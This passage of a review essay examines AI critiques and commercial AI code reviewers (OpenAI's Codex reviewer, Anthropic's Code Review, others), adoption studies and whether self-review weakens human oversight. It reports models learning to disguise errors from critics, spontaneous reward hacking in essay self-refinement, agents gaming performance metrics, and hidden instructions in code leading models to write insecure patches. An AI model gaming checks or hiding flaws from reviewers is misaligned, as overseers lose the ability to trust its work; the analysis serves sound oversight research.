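Lan and colleagues checked whether better critiques led to better revisions. On maths and code, InternLM2-20B, an open model, got 7.2% of its revisions right with critiques that averaged 2.2 out of 10, and 10.3% with critiques that averaged 7.5. With the human-corrected reference critiques, which count as an 8, it got 50.5% right. Accuracy rose with critique score, but it rose far more between 7.5 and 8 than between 2.2 and 7.5. One reason may be that GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the references, so they could contain hints that an ordinary critic couldn't give.

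None of the five main benchmarks measures whether a critique helps a person. A model can score well and still mislead people. Jain and colleagues tested a fact-checker that was usually right, but its explanations and verdicts misled workers when it was wrong. A benchmark would count each wrong verdict as one error, whether a reader would believe it or quickly dismiss it.

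## AI code reviewers in commercial use

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described an AI code reviewer that it ran on all its own code and also offered to customers. Maja Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, led the post. The reviewer is part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which is different from the older Codex model used in the Self-Debug experiments. The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers normally review before merging them into a shared codebase.

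A comment on a pull request may help someone decide whether to accept the change, or lead the author to improve the code. Most published figures measure only the author's response.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues drew on CriticGPT but gave their reviewer much more context. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. This is quick, but it misses faults that depend on the rest of the project. For instance, a change to a function may look fine but break another file that relies on the old version.

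The Codex reviewer can read all the files in a project's repository and run code to check suspected problems. When Trębacz and colleagues gave these abilities to GPT-5, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. They then trained a model specifically for code review. On recent changes to popular open-source projects, human evaluators judged its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of GPT-5 working from the changed lines.

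The training prioritized precision, with a modest loss of recall. Users can shift this balance with written instructions, which can request anything from only the most certain and serious bugs to everything the model can find. They can also set different rules for different parts of a project.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for companies that want to run the reviewer on their own systems, includes the prompt. The prompt limits findings to problems that the change introduced and that the author can act on, and it excludes nitpicks unless they make the change hard to understand. The model gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1 and a priority from 0 to 3, then judges whether the whole change is correct. It can return an empty list of findings, unlike OpenAI's 2022 critic, which always had to find a fault.

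Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation a review needs. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then ran the new reviewer with different limits on its reasoning. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the assumption that checking code can take less computation than writing it, but only for bugs that a model had already found and people had confirmed.

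### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to save more than it costs. They express its value as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure of a bug that would take 300 minutes to deal with if it reached users. Checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 20 in distraction and lost trust. The comment is worth

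0.7 × 300 − 15 − 0.3 × 20 = 189 minutes.

Now suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of a typo that would waste 2 minutes of someone's time. Checking takes 3 minutes, and a false alarm costs the same as before. The value is

0.95 × 2 − 3 − 0.05 × 20 = −2.1 minutes,

so the reviewer should leave the typo alone even though it is almost certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

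With these numbers, the comment about the serious bug would be worth making if it had more than about an 11% chance of being right. The rule therefore requires high precision for serious bugs only if false alarms do a lot of harm. They may, if they lead developers to ignore later comments about real bugs. That harm is hard to estimate, and Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance "an opinionated guess".

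The rule also favours flaws that people can confirm quickly, whereas the reward in CTRL did not depend on how much of a reader's time a critique took or the harm done by a false claim.

### OpenAI's adoption figures

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Authors changed the code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

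OpenAI reports the 52.7% figure when discussing its own engineering workflow, so it probably describes employees rather than customers. The figure is evidence that authors often acted on the comments, but not that their changes improved the code. Authors often had Codex help with the change, and they may have found it easier to follow a doubtful suggestion than to check whether it was right.

The reactions are weaker evidence, because the percentage leaves out everyone who read a comment and didn't react. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This is a more relevant measure, but they give no figures and don't compare the results with similar code that the tool hadn't reviewed.

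### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic released a preview of Code Review for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. The company had been using the system on nearly all its own pull requests. Its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and human reviewers were struggling to keep up.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel. The system then checks the suspected bugs to remove false positives, ranks the rest by severity, and posts a summary and comments on specific lines. Larger changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25. The system can't approve a change, so a person still has to decide whether to accept it.

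The checking step has the same purpose as the meta-verifier that DeepSeek used for proofs, but Anthropic doesn't explain how the checking step works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes the AI researcher Nir Zabari, who complained that the announcement didn't explain what each agent looked for or why the system was better than other tools.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken authentication, the process that verifies users' identities. Anthropic describes this kind of failure as easy to miss but obvious once someone points it out, which makes it ideal for a critique. The engineer fixed the bug before merging the change and said they wouldn't have caught it themselves. In another example, from the open-source storage project TrueNAS, the system found a bug in code next to the change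 it was reviewing. The bug had been silently erasing a store of encryption keys.

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system. Anthropic doesn't separate the system's comments from those written by people, so the increase doesn't show that people reviewed code more carefully. An automatic reviewer can raise the percentage by commenting often, whether or not its comments are correct. Anthropic's system reported problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

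Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. It doesn't explain how engineers mark findings or whether they have to assess each one, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system reports 1,000 problems. Engineers investigate 100 of them, mark 9 as incorrect and ignore the other 900. They have marked 0.9% of all findings as incorrect, but 9% of the findings they investigated, and nobody knows how many of the other 900 are wrong. Engineers may also accept some false claims that sound plausible. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require investigating every finding in a random sample.

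### Copilot, CodeRabbit and Bugbot

Other companies sell similar tools. GitHub, the site where many developers store and review code, offers Copilot, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers Bugbot. CodeRabbit specialises in code review.

These tools comment on different things. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of sampled comments from Cursor's reviewer were about defects, and 86% identified a weakness without proposing a fix. Copilot and CodeRabbit more often suggested improvements to code style or structure. Most AI reviewers named a weakness and proposed a fix in the same comment, while human reviewers were more likely to ask a question.

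Among the tools described here, only the Codex reviewer has a documented link to critique research. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention earlier work on critics. The other products may resemble CriticGPT without being based on it, since programmers had been automating code review in other ways for years.

Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. GitHub's security scanner and Semgrep come from this tradition, and their bots post comments on pull requests much as AI reviewers do. Another approach uses models trained on code and past reviews. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, traces automated review back to such models, which wrote review comments or edited code in response to comments. At Google, code authors dealt with 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying an edit that a model had suggested. People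 wrote the criticism there and the model wrote the revision, the reverse of the arrangement with CriticGPT.

CodeRabbit's early open-source tool prompted GPT-4 with the changed code and a title, description and summary of the change, and asked for comments on exact lines. This required a general-purpose model but no special training in criticism, so the tool's design gives no sign that it drew on critique research.

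### How often developers act on the comments

Independent studies have reached very different conclusions about how often developers act on AI comments, partly because they counted different things.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied early tools that projects could add to GitHub. They used two models to decide whether a comment made a specific suggestion and whether later code followed it, then checked the method against 150 comments that people had labelled. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, ending in November 2025. They counted a code suggestion as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to it. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used 54,713 comments from 341 projects that mainly use Python, and counted how often someone had marked a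 comment's discussion as resolved.

| Source | AI reviewers | What counts | AI (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex, probably at OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7 | not given |
| Sun and colleagues | Four early tools | Later code follows at least one suggestion in the comment | 0.9–19.2 | 60.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 16 AI reviewers | The project adopts a code suggestion | 16.6 | 56.5 |
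| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 72.9 | not compared |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | Same | 67.2 | not compared |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Same | 54.8 | not compared |

The lowest figures come from the oldest tools, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. CodeRabbit's open-source tool had the highest of these, at 19.2%. It attached its comments to particular lines, whereas the two weakest tools commented on whole files. About 40% of the comments from the most popular tool contained no specific suggestion. These results are weak evidence about current models, but the design lessons may still hold. Developers were more likely to act on comments that were short, contained code or came from a review someone had requested.

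The results from Zhong and colleagues are harder to dismiss as outdated. AI reviewers made far more code suggestions than people did (88,011 compared with 25,673), but projects adopted a much smaller share of them. The gap was almost as large for suggestions about defects, where projects adopted 16.7% of those from AI reviewers and 53.7% of those from people. Adoption rates don't count cases where a comment identified a real bug and the author fixed it in a different way. When nobody continued the discussion after a reviewer's opening comment on human-written code, related changes followed 24.5% of AI reviewers' comments and 47.6% of human reviewers' comments.

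When projects adopted AI suggestions, the code grew more in size and complexity than when they adopted human suggestions. This could be because the AI suggestions were worse or because they more often added checks that the code needed, and the comparison can't show which.

The resolution rates in the last three rows look much better, but developers can click "resolve" without changing the code. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the design was intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. In one of those 67, the tool had warned about an input that the code already handled four lines earlier. But in 114 the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved, so the rates also miss some successes. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so it's hard to know why developers left them.

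Copilot's lead over Codex doesn't show that it was more accurate, because only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 89% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, which may be easier to resolve. The paper gives inconsistent dates for the pull requests, so it's unclear which versions of the tools it covers.

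Alenezi explains why a code change can be poor evidence that a problem was fixed. In one example, a reviewer notices that a function for reading quantities accepts −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. The code's author first reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated without changing what the function does. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Another version fixes the problem completely, but a later change to a helper function lets zero through again.

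In Alenezi's simulation, a rule that treated comments as settled once their lines had changed missed nearly three-quarters of the cases where the problem remained. The simulation used artificial histories of small programs, so it can't show how often this happens in real projects. Industrial figures, such as the appliance maker Beko's report that 73.8% of automated comments were resolved, could also include comments whose problems remain.

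Another way to judge these tools is by whether the pull requests they review get merged. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from bots and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. Developers may have ignored unpromising pull requests and left bots as the only commenters, so the gap doesn't show that AI review made the changes worse or that human review would have got them merged.

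Chowdhury and colleagues also searched the comments for words that suggest an important problem, such as a crash or security hole. In 60% of the abandoned changes that only bots had commented on, at most 30% of the comments counted as important. They blame the unimportant comments for the abandonment, but they didn't examine merged changes, which might have had just as high a share of them. The bots also included static-analysis tools, so the result isn't specifically about language models.

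### Human review as the volume of code grows

These studies measure what authors do with a comment. A larger concern for oversight is whether people keep reading the code themselves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

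| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Any AI review | 19 | 84 |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Those silent approvals could reflect trust in the AI or a lack of time, and some may have followed a careful reading. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so company policy caused part of the fall in human review.

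The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after developers merged AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss bugs that nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

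*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests in open-source projects that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. This suggests that projects have become more careful about checking agents' work, though the figures don't measure how closely anyone reads it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. The review rate for changes without traces of AI stayed at about 80%. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once, had a review rate below 30%. Over time, there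 were also fewer review comments relative to the amount of code, for both human-written and AI-written changes.

### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

OpenAI warns that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee that the code is safe to deploy. In a talk about the Codex reviewer, Trębacz said the company was already starting to see people rely on it for verification. OpenAI tracks how often problems get past the reviewer as an indirect measure of this risk, and she said the risk was not yet prominent.

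Jain and colleagues saw the same over-reliance when their AI fact-checker was wrong. A clean review of a faulty program is also wrong, but it lists no flaw for the reader to check. None of the field studies measured how often developers missed a bug after a clean review.

OpenAI's preference for precision makes this kind of over-reliance more harmful, because a reviewer that reports only the bugs it is fairly sure of will give more faulty changes a clean review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 changes each contain a serious bug and the AI reviewer catches 60. A careful person who notices half of any set of bugs would catch 20 of the remaining 40 by also reading the code. If people stop reading changes that have had a clean review, all 40 will get through, only slightly fewer than the 50 that a careful person would miss without any AI.

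## When the same model writes the answer and the critique

Trębacz pointed out in a talk that the same Codex model both writes and reviews code. In 2022, OpenAI had also trained one model to write and criticise summaries, partly so that the critic would know as much as the author. But such a model's critiques may become less useful to a person checking its work.

Critiques could disappear for three reasons. As a critic, the model may repeat the mistakes it made as an author. Training may teach it to write answers that satisfy the critic, whether or not they are right. Or the model may fix the flaws it can see before a person sees the answer, which leaves the critic with nothing to report. This early correction would eliminate the most critiques, but it isn't harmful in itself.

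### Errors fixed before a person looks

Suppose a large program contains 100 errors. The critic finds 60 of them, and a person working independently finds half of any set of errors. If the person sees the critic's reports and also reads the program, they will find 20 of the other 40 errors and miss 20. Now suppose the model fixes the critic's 60 errors before the person reads the program. The critic then has nothing to report, but the person still finds 20 of the remaining 40 errors and misses 20, so the finished program is just as good.

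If the critic finds a share c of N errors and the person finds a share h of any set, the number they miss is

N(1 − c)(1 − h)

in either order. The errors that the critic overlooks may be unusually hard, so the person may find fewer than half of them, but that raises the number missed equally in both cases.

Early correction does harm only if a clean review makes the person less careful, as OpenAI fears it might. If the share of remaining errors the person finds drops from h to h′, they miss another N(1 − c)(h − h′) errors. With 40 errors remaining, a drop from half to a quarter means the person misses 30 instead of 20.

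The example also assumes that the person accepts every true report and that the model fixes every error without creating new ones. In practice, people sometimes dismiss valid comments, and early correction avoids that loss. But it also means that nobody filters out the critic's false claims before the model acts on them, and filtering was contractors' main contribution when they worked with CriticGPT. The corrected program also looks clean, so the person no longer sees 60 reported errors that would warn them to read it closely. A list of the model's fixes would preserve some of that warning.

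Early correction could also make a useful critic look useless in an experiment. If researchers gave people the corrected programs with and without the critic's comments, they would find no difference, because no comments would be left to show. They would have to use the uncorrected drafts to measure what the critic contributed.

There is some evidence that reasoning models already correct themselves in this way. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems from nine datasets and judge whether solutions were right. They measured how much a judge helps with

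gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

If a model solves 70% of the problems, and 85% of the solutions that the judge accepts are right, then trying again until the judge accepts a solution could raise the model's accuracy by at most 15 percentage points.

Older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained something from judging their own solutions, but reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for the older families. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models had already checked their work while solving the problem, leaving few errors to find in a second check. This explanation is plausible, though counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking.

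They also found that models better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, which they attribute to a bias towards familiar reasoning. Early correction could produce the same result without any bias. In the example, the critic misses 40 of the original 100 errors. Once the model has fixed the other 60, only those 40 remain, so the share of errors the critic misses rises from 40% to 100% even though the critic hasn't changed.

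### Errors that the author and critic share

A critic may accept many of its own wrong answers because it is lenient with all answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a paper on medical image questions, separates this leniency from self-preference by having six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the writer's identity hidden. It cautions that a model's preference for its own wrong answers could come from their style as well as from shared blind spots. Early correction could also contribute, because the errors that remain are the ones the model failed to notice. Whatever the cause, the model's own critique won't help a human reviewer much with those errors.

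Using a different model as the critic doesn't guarantee that its blind spots will be different. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models err on the same questions, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. The simplest version of the measure is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

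where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this to take account of whether the models choose the same wrong option and how much probability they give it.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and marks remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

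More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. If this trend continues, using a critic from another developer will provide less and less independence. However, the evidence is correlational, and the similarity measure relies on multiple-choice questions. Two models that choose the same wrong option could still notice different problems when reviewing a long program.

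### Do models favour their own writing?

A model might also be too lenient with an answer because it wrote it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own text and tended to prefer it. Models that were better at recognising their own text preferred it more strongly, and fine-tuning increased both the recognition and the preference.

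Such a preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a strong model's answer may really be better. Researchers therefore began looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. But a judge that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers more or less at random, and it will then often choose its own bad one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question:

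self-preference = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being picked over a better answer. This was only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers when the alternative was the same better answer. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance, 6.5 points less than it gave those of other models. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance when re-examined.

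Some self-preference remained, and it may grow with capability. On open-ended requests, Roytburg and colleagues found none in the Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, but 4.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. A panel of three other models decided which answers were better, so part of the measured self-preference could come from the panel and the Qwen models judging quality differently.

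Other recent work also suggests that the effect is smaller than it first seemed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the work and the strictness of the judges. Labels affected scores more than true authorship did. In one comparison, work labelled as the judge's own averaged about 5.1 and work labelled as someone else's about 4.6, regardless of who had produced it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models like model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, using a different model as the judge wouldn't remove the bias.

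Most of these experiments asked a judge to choose between answers, whereas a critic usually looks for flaws in one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that task by having models rate a single code change, or patch, for a real software problem. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh conversation, it scored a working patch higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the request to rate the patch came as a follow-up, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one response. In these two settings, scores rose most for faulty patches.

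Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such drop when it rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, so the format alone wasn't responsible. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared mostly when the model had just produced the work in the same conversation. In another test, hidden instructions in the code had led models to write insecure patches, and one set-up made a model five times as likely to approve these patches.

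Khullar and colleagues note that this problem is fairly easy to avoid by moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a review. The shared conversation is therefore more of a concern here than the shared model. But starting a new conversation doesn't help with errors that the model wouldn't recognise in any conversation.

### Answers written to satisfy the critic

If training rewards a model for passing the critic's check, the model can learn to avoid errors or to make them harder for the critic to notice. In the earlier example, the program has 100 errors, and the critic can see 60 of them. If the model learns to avoid all 60, 40 remain and the person misses 20. If it avoids 30 and disguises the other 30, 70 remain and the person misses 35. The critic reports nothing in either case, so the person can't tell from its silence whether the model avoided the errors or disguised some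 of them. The person may miss more than 35 if the disguises also fool people.

Something similar can happen even when the model isn't being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay out of 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Three people then graded each version using the same criteria as the model, without seeing the earlier versions.

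The model's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The model and the human graders agreed strongly only about grammar and punctuation. The human graders found that the essays' depth, detail and style either stopped improving after the first revision or got worse in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge misjudged essays in the same way because they were the same model. Their results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays one at a time, without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to those of the human graders. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. As in the work on self-attribution, sharing a conversation seems to have distorted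 the scores more than sharing a model. Pan and colleagues never tried two different models, so they couldn't completely separate these effects.

The problem was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were also inflated, but the human graders' scores rose in the later rounds. The experiment was small, and people often disagree about essays, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

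Similar failures occur when the check is a measurement instead of a critic. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised programs to run faster or score better. In 73.8% of the attempts to speed up code for graphics chips, the measure used to guide the agent improved but performance on the real task did not.

OpenAI keeps the automated checks it uses to train Codex separate from the reviewer it gives to developers. One reason, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that a model trained too hard to pass a checker may learn habits that make later review worse, such as writing overly cautious or stylised code. A checker used in training can also have extra information about the task, while a reviewer has to work on real projects whose requirements are often incomplete.

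With this separation, training doesn't directly reward code for getting past the reviewer that developers see. But if the checker and the reviewer have the same blind spots, a model that learns to get past the checker will also get past the reviewer. In the talk, Trębacz said that one risk is code written to avoid being caught, and that using the same model as author and reviewer could make this happen by default.

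### How well Codex reviews its own code

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence from a code reviewer in everyday use. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

In their test of how much computation a review needs, Trębacz and colleagues also compared reviews of Codex's code with reviews of human-written code. At every limit on its reasoning, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code, and that share fell faster than it did for human-written code as the limit was tightened.

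They conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective, suggesting that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened." They acknowledge that they can't measure this cleanly or directly and that the two kinds of pull request may differ in other ways. Even with those caveats, their conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports.

The 46% and 53% cover only the comments that the reviewer made. If the reviewer shared a blind spot with the author, it would not comment on the bugs they both missed, and neither figure would reflect that. Suppose Codex's code and human-written code each contain 100 bugs, and the reviewer reports 30 of the bugs in Codex's code and 60 of those in the human-written code. If authors act on half of the comments in both cases, the two rates will be identical, even though the reviewer missed 70 bugs in Codex's code and 40 in the human-written code.

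The 7-point gap is hard to interpret too. The comments on Codex's code might be less accurate, or the person responsible might not understand that code well enough to act on them. Codex may also handle different kinds of tasks from those that people do themselves. OpenAI doesn't say how many comments it counted, so the gap could be partly due to chance. It also doesn't say how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, so there is no rate to compare with the 36%. Even if that rate were higher, the difference could mean that Codex writes better code, fixes more errors before review, or makes errors that its reviewer can't detect.

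The test on known problems is the better evidence because it counts what the reviewer missed, and the reviewer did worse on Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that errors in Codex's code may be harder to find. Early correction would have that effect, since it removes the easy errors first. Shared blind spots would too, and the test probably understates them. An earlier OpenAI reviewer had found all the problems in the test, so it left out any that both versions of the reviewer would miss.

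These results show that the reviewer still finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code, but determining whether oversight is weakening would require repeating the measurements on successive versions of Codex.

A better test would take a random sample of pull requests by Codex and by people, including those that received a clean review. Engineers would search them for bugs without seeing the reviewer's comments, and the researchers would check how many of those bugs the reviewer had reported. Showing the clean reviews to another group of engineers would reveal whether those reviews make them search less carefully. This would measure shared errors separately from the harm from early correction.

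### Stronger critics and separate critics

One reply to these worries is that a model which gets better at writing code also gets better at criticising it. OpenAI expects this, and its larger models in 2022 were better at finding flaws in their own summaries. Lu and colleagues found partial support in the Qwen models they studied, where training for reasoning made the models much better at checking solutions from other model families but made self-checking less useful.

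Two tests from 2026 measured whether a different model reviews work better than the model that wrote it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude, not because it was a different model. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better at reviewing the work than Claude.

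Planted errors also reveal little about blind spots that an author and critic share, because Claude might not have made those errors itself. The records of Claude's reviews also have problems. Song excluded one run because nearly all of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and couldn't verify the other Claude runs against the original output.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used errors the models made naturally. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent programming problems, and each then reviewed both sets without running the code. The table shows how many solutions were correct.

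| Author | Reviewer | Before review | After review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. If shared errors were the main obstacle, each model should have been clearly better at fixing the other's mistakes. But GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong solutions, not far below the 26 that Claude fixed. GPT-5.5 also fixed as many of Claude's errors as Claude did, but it broke 13 solutions that had worked.

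The reviewers in this test returned a finished program instead of a critique, so they could succeed by solving the problem themselves, as could the critics that hand over solutions. Claude working alone got 106 solutions right, slightly more than the best pairing, at about half the cost. People did not receive the reviews in either study.

A separate critic could also be weaker than the model that writes the answers, so a developer could use an older model that took no part in the newer one's training. Jin and colleagues found that critiques by Qwen3-1.7B raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on competition maths from 71.7% to 75.0%, although the smaller model solved only 40% of the problems on its own. That gain is two problems out of 60, and they didn't check whether a second attempt without a critique would have done as well. Goel and colleagues found that strong models learned more from weaker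 models when the two made different mistakes, but the weaker models supplied answers rather than critiques.

A weak critic may miss different errors than the model that wrote the answer, but it will also miss errors that are too subtle for it. Training one model for both jobs was meant to avoid that problem. A developer can use both approaches. The model that wrote the answer can first correct the errors it finds, and a separate critic that played no part in that model's training can then critique the result for the human evaluator.

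How much this arrangement helps depends on how often the two critics miss the same errors. In the example, 40 errors remain after the author's own corrections, and a person without further help misses 20. If a separate critic finds 60% of these errors, as it would of any others, it will report 24, and the person will miss 8 of the other 16. If it misses most of the errors the author missed and reports only 4, the person will miss 18 of the other 36.
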